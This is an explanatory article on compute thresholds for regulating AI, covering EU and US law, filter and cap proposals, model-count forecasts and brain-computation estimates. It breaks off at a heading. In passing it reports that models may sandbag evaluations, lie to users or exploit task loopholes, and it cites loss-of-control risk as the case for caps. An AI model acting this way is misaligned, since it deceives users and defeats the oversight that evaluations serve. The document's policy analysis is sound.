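# Compute thresholds for dangerous AI and the uncertainty about how much computation the human brain does

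## What compute thresholds measure and why the brain enters the discussion

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers train a model by having computers adjust the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a very large body of data. More computation in training has generally meant a more capable model, and lawmakers have relied on that pattern. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two best-known cases. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Some proposed international agreements go further and would forbid training above a given threshold.

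Lawmakers have to set a compute threshold before anyone knows how much compute makes an AI model dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of pausing AI development, concedes that the risk of catastrophic failure is inherently hard to assess and defends compute as a pragmatic but indirect proxy for it. Most of the evidence about where to set the threshold comes from existing AI models. The human brain offers a different kind of evidence, but estimates of how much computation it performs differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

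### Operations and operations per second

Compute thresholds are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. The AI Act's definition, in *Article 3* as published by the European Commission, is slightly wider and covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

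Heim and Koessler give a simple conversion. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running flat out for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Real training runs use thousands of chips, and these never run flat out, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore uses four factors:

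C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average.

Take GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. With 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and the 50 per cent utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its own worked cases, the sum is

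25,000 × 8.2 × 10⁶ s × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The law-journal article puts 10²⁶ at roughly five times GPT-4's training compute. That implies a total of about 2 × 10²⁵ and, if the leaked figures are right, a utilisation nearer 31 per cent. The two results differ by a factor of 1.6, which is more than the 30 per cent error the Commission allows in developers' estimates of their own totals, but both place GPT-4 above the European threshold and below the American one. An error of this size matters mainly for models close to a threshold, and it is much smaller than the uncertainty about the brain.

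A limit on computing speed differs from a limit on total computation, because a fast cluster can reach in hours a total that takes a slow one months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that an international agreement could specify either. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, the largest AI data centre in late May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, which had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s. The H100 is a newer Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 50 per cent utilisation, Prometheus would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under seven and a half hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. At the same utilisation, GPT-4's cluster would have needed a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly ten months to reach 10²⁶.

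Time also limits how much computation one site can supply to a training run. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive before the run ends. Nine months on Prometheus would yield about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of known models, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Training compute and inference compute

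Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, and what to include in that total is partly a matter of convention. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on general data. Fine-tuning, which is shorter later training on selected examples, usually adds about 1 per cent, and other companies may repeat it many times on the same model. The AI Act's total is cumulative. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 unpublished synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. But if a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, the developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore have a modest total even though some of its ability comes from a very large training run.

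Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to respond to requests. One response takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Extra inference compute can also make a model more capable, because a developer can let it reason longer before it answers, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British regimes and found that none of them addresses inference. Current legal compute thresholds therefore almost always apply to training compute.

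### Why regulators count computation at all

Regulators care about what a model can do, and evaluators can test for that, but the tests are reliable only once the model exists. By then the developer has already spent the money, and the model may already be open to theft or misuse. The developer can estimate the compute total before training, because it has to be planned. For a common type of language model, the Commission gives the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of word fragments (tokens) in the training data. For example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

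Heim and Koessler point out other practical advantages of measuring compute. Cloud companies can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer can tune a model to score higher or lower on a particular test, but can't cut training compute using the same methods without making the model less capable. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

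The connection to danger is much looser. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that all three correlations are imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that training compute thresholds, if regulators use them at all, may work best as a cheap first screen. These arguments do little to determine where to set a threshold. The advantages of timing and verification are reasons to count operations, but they apply equally to a threshold of 10²³ or 10²⁷.

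### Filter thresholds and compute caps

How much a wrong threshold matters depends on what happens when a model exceeds it. A filter threshold triggers duties, such as notifying an authority or evaluating the model, without prohibiting anything, while a compute cap bans training or running any model above it. Koopmanschap and Barten draw much the same distinction in treaty proposals, using the terms "regulated" and "strict". Permit schemes fall between the two because developers may proceed only after obtaining approval. Some proposals combine these types, with reporting required at a low threshold and a prohibition at a higher one.

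Suppose that models become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP but lawmakers set the threshold at 10²⁵. If the threshold is a filter, some companies do paperwork and testing for harmless models, and regulators spend time reading the results, though the AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If the threshold is a cap, society goes without every useful model between the two figures, and nobody can test those models to show that they are safe, because training them is illegal. Now suppose that models become dangerous at 10²⁴ instead. A filter at 10²⁵ would let some dangerous models through without scrutiny, though other laws may still apply to them. A cap at 10²⁵ would allow developers to train dangerous models legally.

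Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler suggest as a rule of thumb that it should trigger less burdensome and less final duties than more precise measures would, and that stricter requirements should, all else equal, have higher thresholds. Advocates of a low cap want the strictest requirement to apply far below the compute used for the largest models. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because all else is not equal if a cap that is too low delays useful technology by some years while one that is too high permits an irreversible catastrophe. But the case for a low cap depends entirely on that premise, which compute calculations cannot establish.

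### Best guesses, percentiles and safety margins

Lawmakers who are unsure where danger begins still have to decide how cautious to be when they set a threshold. A dairy faces a similar choice when it dates its milk. Suppose it observes a large batch of cartons and finds that a tenth have soured by day 8 and half by day 12. Day 8 is the 10th percentile, the value below which a tenth of the results lie. Day 12 is the 50th percentile, or median, which is one kind of central value, a single best guess at how long a carton lasts. If the dairy printed day 12 on the label, half its cartons would be sour by that date. It prints day 8 instead, or perhaps day 7, and the deliberate gap between the best guess and the printed date is a safety margin.

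For a given state of technical knowledge, the compute that a dangerous AI system needs is a single unknown quantity, so a percentile expresses a forecaster's degree of belief rather than a frequency across many cases. A forecaster whose 10th percentile is 10²⁴ FLOP thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is lower. An equally well-informed forecaster may have a different 10th percentile.

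The choice of central value matters a lot because the candidates differ by powers of ten. If 10²⁴, 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ are equally likely, the median is 10²⁶, but the mean is about 3.4 × 10²⁷, more than thirty times higher, because the largest number makes up almost all of the sum. Safety margins for compute are correspondingly wide. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow a buffer of about a factor of ten for just one unknown, future techniques that make an already trained model more capable.

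### Why the brain matters

Lawmakers are most concerned about AI models that nobody has trained yet, and existing models are an awkward guide to those. The human brain is the only known system with general human-level ability, and it does not depend on the current state of AI engineering. Whatever computation it performs is evidently enough for that ability, if suitably organised. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, explains this reasoning with the analogy of a bridge. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and knows of only one existing bridge there. They can count its bricks or, if it is made of steel, work out how many bricks would do the same job. If the answer is 100,000, that many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

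A brain estimate is likewise an estimate of the FLOP/s sufficient to match the brain's performance of tasks, given software that may be very hard to write, not of the minimum needed. This limits its use for setting a threshold safely below the point of danger, which requires knowing the least compute that could suffice. A brain estimate can only suggest an upper bound on that amount.

The estimate is also a speed, while most laws set a threshold for total computation. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, which is about the peak speed of a single H100. Comparing that figure with a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP requires multiplying it by a length of time, and the choice of that time is open to dispute. The computation needed to run a system also differs from the computation needed to train it, because training means running the system many times. Carlsmith's example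 is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which trained on about five million games.

There are three broad views on how to use compute thresholds. Some people want lawmakers to set the threshold near the training compute of the largest current models and use it mainly as a filter. Others want to cap training compute well below that level. Critics of both approaches would stop relying on thresholds. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that thresholds don't account for gains at inference and depend on a steadier link between training compute and capability than the evidence supports. The three groups disagree about four questions: how much computation the brain performs, whether that figure is any guide to the compute that a dangerous AI needs, whether a rule should follow the best guess or a low percentile, and how quickly better methods make a fixed threshold obsolete.

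## Setting the line near today's largest models

Most legislators who have adopted a compute threshold have set it close to the largest training runs of their day, so that it covers only a handful of companies. Those companies must report to an authority, test their models and protect them from theft, while everyone else is exempt. The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to know how much compute makes a model dangerous. People have used and tested existing models for months or years, so another model of similar size is unlikely to behave in many unexpected ways. A model trained with several times more compute than any before it might well behave unexpectedly, and there is least evidence about it when it first appears, so a regulator with few staff gains most by examining such models first.

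### Computation as a first screen

Heim and Koessler defend this approach by starting from a trade-off between how easy a measure is to take and how closely it tracks risk. Ideally regulators would estimate the harm a model might do, but there is little history to estimate from. Tests of a model's abilities track risk more closely than compute does, but they come only after training and are hard to do well. Evaluators struggle to prove that an ability is absent, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. A developer can also choose flattering tests, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

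Their answer is to use compute to pick out a small group of models, then evaluate those models to decide which safeguards each one needs. Regulators in other fields already work like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does more thorough work only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform doesn't become harmful at exactly that number.

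The sequence corrects only one kind of error. When an evaluation shows that a model above the threshold is harmless, Heim and Koessler would let the developer relax any security measures it had taken as a precaution, but nobody evaluates a dangerous model below it. The size of that risk depends on where the threshold sits, and they describe three positions, with figures for mid-2024:

- Above the frontier (10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP), a threshold catches only models larger than any yet trained. It concentrates on the least familiar models and may miss risky ones that already exist.
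- At the frontier (10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP), it also takes in the best existing models, which may already show warning signs. Governments can then check developers' assurances for themselves.
- Below the frontier (10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP), it gives the widest margin of safety and creates the most unnecessary work.

They regard the lowest position as very cautious for 2024, but think it could become justified if society adapts too slowly to more capable models. Wherever the threshold is set, they want regulators to judge models as people will use them. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

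Heim and Koessler acknowledge weaknesses in using compute as a measure. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. The risk from a given ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope, none of which a FLOP count measures. The link between compute and capability is only a pattern in past data. Hooker thinks it is already too weak to base a rule on, whereas Heim and Koessler expect it to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to react.

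Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) concede in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* that pre-training compute has already become a poorer guide to capability. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Developers now also improve models through longer reasoning at the time of use, data that other models generate, and training in which a model learns from its own attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, whereas Heim and Koessler had called 1 per cent usual.

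Erben and colleagues still favour compute thresholds, but for the narrower purpose of identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time. They think it is increasingly difficult to use thresholds to track a fixed level of capability. On that view, a threshold ranks models by size and implies little about how dangerous any of them is, so it is easier to defend as a filter but is a poor basis for a compute cap.

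### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required a company to report to the government if it was training or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report it.

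A cluster at that limit would need about 100,000 H100 chips. At 50 per cent utilisation it would take 23 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁶ s ≈ 23 days.

The cluster figure covered facilities that could complete a reportable training run within a month. This comparison is only an illustration, because the order did not explain any of its three figures. The figures were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. Heim and Koessler read 10²⁶ as a threshold for future models, because no developer had officially reported a model trained with that much compute by July 2024. They estimated that renting chips for the final training run alone would cost about $70 million, which very few developers could have afforded.

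The duties were correspondingly light. Companies had to tell the government about their plans, describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which a thief would need to copy), and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler think it pushed companies to test anyway, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

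They are less sure about the biological figure. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many small laboratories. Data quality matters much more to these tools, and researchers have not established how their abilities grow with compute. One biological model had probably passed 10²³ operations by mid-2024. The case for a threshold near the frontier is weakest for these tools, because it depends on a reliable link between compute and capability and on a small number of developers, and neither is certain here.

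President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other laws still use its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had used the same threshold to define "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the new administration announced in May it would rescind. California then used 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model in SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same figure, and Illinois followed with SB 315. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the number to a decree, which also sets it at 10²⁶.

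California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that cross a compute threshold and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so smaller and smaller firms will be able to cross any fixed threshold. A revenue test exempts these firms from the heaviest duties without raising the compute threshold, but it also exempts a small firm whose model is dangerous.

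### The European thresholds

The EU uses two figures for different purposes. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, and so whether its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It comes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines and applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that 10²³ is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. With the Commission's own approximation, C ≈ 6 × P × D, the size of that dataset follows:

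D ≈ 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens, or about 17 trillion.

A larger model trained on less data can easily fall below 10²³ FLOP. The model in the earlier example, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP even though it had almost four times as many parameters. The Commission therefore treats 10²³ as an indication, since a model above it may lack generality and one below it may have enough.

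The higher figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The law presumes that a model trained with more computation than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that it therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an official set of questions and answers, explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Its examples of the risks include help with building chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models, and it estimates that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Erben and colleagues likewise think that legislators probably chose 10²⁵ to match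 the leading models at the time of drafting.

The Commission, its outside experts, and Heim and Koessler all justify these figures by referring to AI models that already existed or that developers were expected to build next. None of their reasons involves an estimate of the human brain's computation. The American order gave no derivation. Any resemblance between a legal threshold and a figure calculated from the brain is therefore no evidence that the brain estimate is right.

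A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the developer hears of the decision. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

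These provisions make the European threshold roughly the kind of filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. But the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's official explanation, calls for thresholds to be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk. That is a higher standard than Heim and Koessler claim compute can meet.

Article 51, in the text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Calls to change it began before the duties applied. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.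 Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ because, they argued, 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

The European Commission has been slow to revise the threshold. An internal note listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". Amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose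 models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold apparently still stood in late November, since Uuk (2026) covered the latest work on the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* without mentioning a change.

The threshold now has more serious consequences. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Enforcement still depends heavily on what developers declare. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers calculate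 total compute twice, once from their hardware and once from the size of the model and its data, so that regulators can look for discrepancies.

Meanwhile, the largest models have grown. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest known model of 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is five times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and half the American threshold of 10²⁶. Grok 4 took about ten times as much as Gemini Ultra, or fifty times the European threshold and five times the American one. The American threshold is therefore within a factor of ten of the largest model, but the European one no longer is. The tenfold increase that Erben and colleagues propose would return the European threshold to almost exactly the position it had relative to the largest model at the end of 2023.

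### How many models a fixed threshold catches

The number of models in scope matters a great deal to this approach, because close evaluation takes skilled people and regulators have few of them. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They start with the total computation available for AI and work down to individual models.

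1. They project that this total grows about 4.1-fold a year. The figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from a detailed forecast of chip supply and 6.3-fold from the growth of training compute between 2017 and 2023, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assume that developers spend 40 per cent of the total on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
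3. They assume that the largest training run of each year takes between 5 and 50 per cent of all the training compute, and draw a value from that range.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In the 2023 data about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and most of the remainder to models up to ten times smaller again.
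5. They fill each size range with randomly drawn models until its share of the compute runs out, and count the models above each threshold.

Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median result, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, while the last counts only the models released in that year.

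| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

On these figures, a threshold of 10²⁵ soon stops being selective. More models cross it each year than the year before, with median estimates of 32 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ delays the problem by about two years, since the median number of models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028 is close to the median number above 10²⁵ at the end of 2026.

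The intervals probably understate the uncertainty. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell within the 90 per cent interval. But they had also used data from those years to set up the model, so this tests its consistency more than its ability to predict. Several of the quantities rest on only six or seven annual observations. Epoch AI's database also includes only models that are notable for their cost, use, performance or influence, so Kumar and Manning regard their medians as closer to lower bounds, especially for models far below the frontier.

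Projections of the number of models above 10²⁵ depend heavily on the method. Erben and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data, and their projections for dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to be much help to a regulator planning its staffing. Kumar and Manning get a narrower range partly because they sensibly assume that total computing capacity limits how many very large models anyone can train.

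When the forecast was made, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ and 2 were above 10²⁶. Less than a year earlier, Heim and Koessler had found one officially reported model above 10²⁵ on the European market, and outside estimates that placed a few more above it. Erben and colleagues point out that developers seldom publish their training compute, so a count for late 2026 would have to rely largely on outside estimates. Bertuzzi's "tens of models" fits the forecast but is too vague to test it.

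The number of models above the threshold also differs from the number that a law covers. The AI Act does not apply to models available only outside the EU, and developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for a new one, which increases the number covered. The Commission's guidelines limit this to changes that use more than a third of the original training compute, so most fine-tuning will not add to the count.

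### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Legislators could keep the number of covered models from growing by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run. Under Kumar and Manning's proposal, a regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter, and for the next three months the rules would apply to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year, which is within the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues think regulators should examine.

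Kumar and Manning forecast a stable count largely because they assume that compute will continue to be divided among models in the same proportions relative to the largest one. If every training run grows fourfold, the number within a factor of ten of the largest stays the same. The historical record offers only moderate support for this assumption. The observed counts varied widely but showed no steady rise, with 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

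Erben and colleagues see practical problems with an automatic rule. A developer planning a model could not be sure whether it would be covered at release. Leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing when to reveal their largest runs. A company that announced an enormous model would raise the threshold, exempting its rivals' models and its own older ones. They lean towards continuous assessment by a dedicated expert body, with formal reviews twice a year and published projections of the future threshold. Because training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months should allow for compute to roughly double.

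A moving threshold also has a less practical problem, because it can treat identical models differently. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the largest run is 2 × 10²⁶. The rules cover the model because it is within a factor of ten of the largest run. If another company completes a run of 4 × 10²⁶ a year later, the rules would no longer cover a new model identical to the first.

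This is reasonable if the danger lies mainly in novelty, because people have had a year to discover what such models can do and to prepare for it. But if the danger lies in particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the models are as dangerous as before and more people can now afford to train them. Heim and Koessler accept both lines of reasoning, so they do not say in advance whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, while better defences and a better understanding of existing models are reasons to raise it.

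Erben and colleagues favor raising the threshold. They would lower it only as a last resort, because that would bring in many old models, and they would deal with dangerous smaller models by other means. In the EU, the obvious means is the Commission's power to designate individual models below the threshold. The Commission needs evidence to do this, but the developers of these models have had no duty to notify it or to carry out the systemic-risk evaluations. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from the scientific panel, outside researchers or the Commission's own tests.

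## Capping training well below today's largest models

With a filter, evaluators judge a model after a developer has trained it or nearly finished training it. Some researchers think that is too late for the most dangerous systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk and one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Meta's Prometheus data centre, at 50 per cent utilisation, would reach the limit in about 45 minutes. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe.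 By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

### Why evaluation may come too late

Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the numbers that make up the model, and no one can read those numbers to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point to existing models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent it. They infer that a superintelligence made the same way could easily pursue goals nobody intended, and that people would then be unable to correct the mistake. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

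Testing such a system after training would be little use if nobody could contain it by then. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the same team, gives this as the reason for limiting compute instead of capabilities. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre 2024, expanded 2025) adds that a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under great pressure to use it, and that an ability is very hard to withdraw once many people have it. Once dangerous models existed, governments would also have to control everyone who runs them, not just those who train them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more invasive.

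A rule therefore has to take effect before anyone trains the dangerous model. If lawmakers set the limit at their median estimate of the compute that model needs, they should expect an even chance that the limit is too high, so advocates of caps want it well below the median. Someone who expects dangerous abilities to appear gradually, in models that people can still switch off, has much less reason to replace testing with a ban.

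### Four proposals

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those trained with 10²¹ or more. Developers in the regulated band would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. The band starts so low that the 3.8-billion-parameter model used earlier as an example took 75 times the minimum compute. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which took about twenty times the permitted compute. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever compute they need. Miotti calls the thresholds imperfect proxies and requires a review at least once a year, but the treaty gives no reason for either figure.

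In the same year, David Dalrymple, whose proposal Aguirre cites for its method of counting, drafted rules with two thresholds but gave no figure for either. Above the lower, "frontier" threshold, government or international inspectors would test a model for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's compute budget, and could pause the run. Above the higher, "horizon" threshold, training would be illegal by default. To go ahead, a developer would have to convince a supermajority of an international board of experts and get the agreement of every party to the rules.

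Aguirre's 2025 version caps both the total computation behind any output of a model, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which the model runs, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The speed limit is roughly that of 100,000 H100s running at full capacity. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He notes that the cap on total compute exceeded the training compute of any model then in existence, and it is still twice the compute used to train Grok 4. It would prevent the next few increases in scale, whereas Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement would return developers to a scale that the leading companies passed years ago.

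The MIRI agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from 10²² FLOP. Between those thresholds, developers would have to hand over their code, give supervised access to their data and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. This is a much heavier burden than enacted laws impose. For any model that existed before the agreement, further training would be legal only up to 10²³ FLOP.

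| Proposal | Ban above | Supervision or reporting from | What counts | Reason for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | Compute used to develop the system, in 32-bit operations | None given |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | "Horizon", no figure | "Frontier", no figure | All computation in the model's ancestry since September 2021 | No figures to explain |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP in total; 10²⁰ FLOP/s in operation | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | All computation behind an output, including that of earlier models | Total is above any model of the time; adjustable as evidence improves |
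| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for further training of older models | 10²² FLOP | Each training run, in 16-bit equivalents or actual operations, whichever is higher | Margin below an unknown danger point |

These drafts count FLOP in different ways. Computers can store numbers in longer or shorter formats, and Aguirre warns that a chip's speed can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on the format and the machine's design. Miotti counts 32-bit operations and gives no rate for converting the shorter formats common in AI training. Dalrymple suggests counting an 8-bit multiplication as 1 and a 32-bit one as 1.3, and would set the exact weights by experiment.

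A larger discrepancy comes from which computation each author counts. Suppose a small model is trained with 10²³ FLOP on text written by a larger model, whose own training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. European law leaves the larger model's training out of the small model's total. Dalrymple would count it, along with the training of any model that helped produce the larger one, back to September 2021. Under Dalrymple's proposal, data that a developer can prove is older than that needs no further accounting. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which set out Aguirre's method in detail, also count the larger model's training, but not failed attempts that people discarded. Counting the larger model raises the small model's total by a factor of about 5,000, far more than the difference between number formats.

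The proposals also differ on which way a threshold should move. Miotti expects that it will have to fall as methods improve. Dalrymple would raise both thresholds slightly every day on a published schedule, because a long pause that ended all at once could bring a sudden jump in capabilities. He would cut them only when the expert board votes that a discovery has made training more efficient. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The United States and China are the council's first members and each has a veto, so either could undo an urgent cut by withholding approval.

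### How MIRI chose its figures

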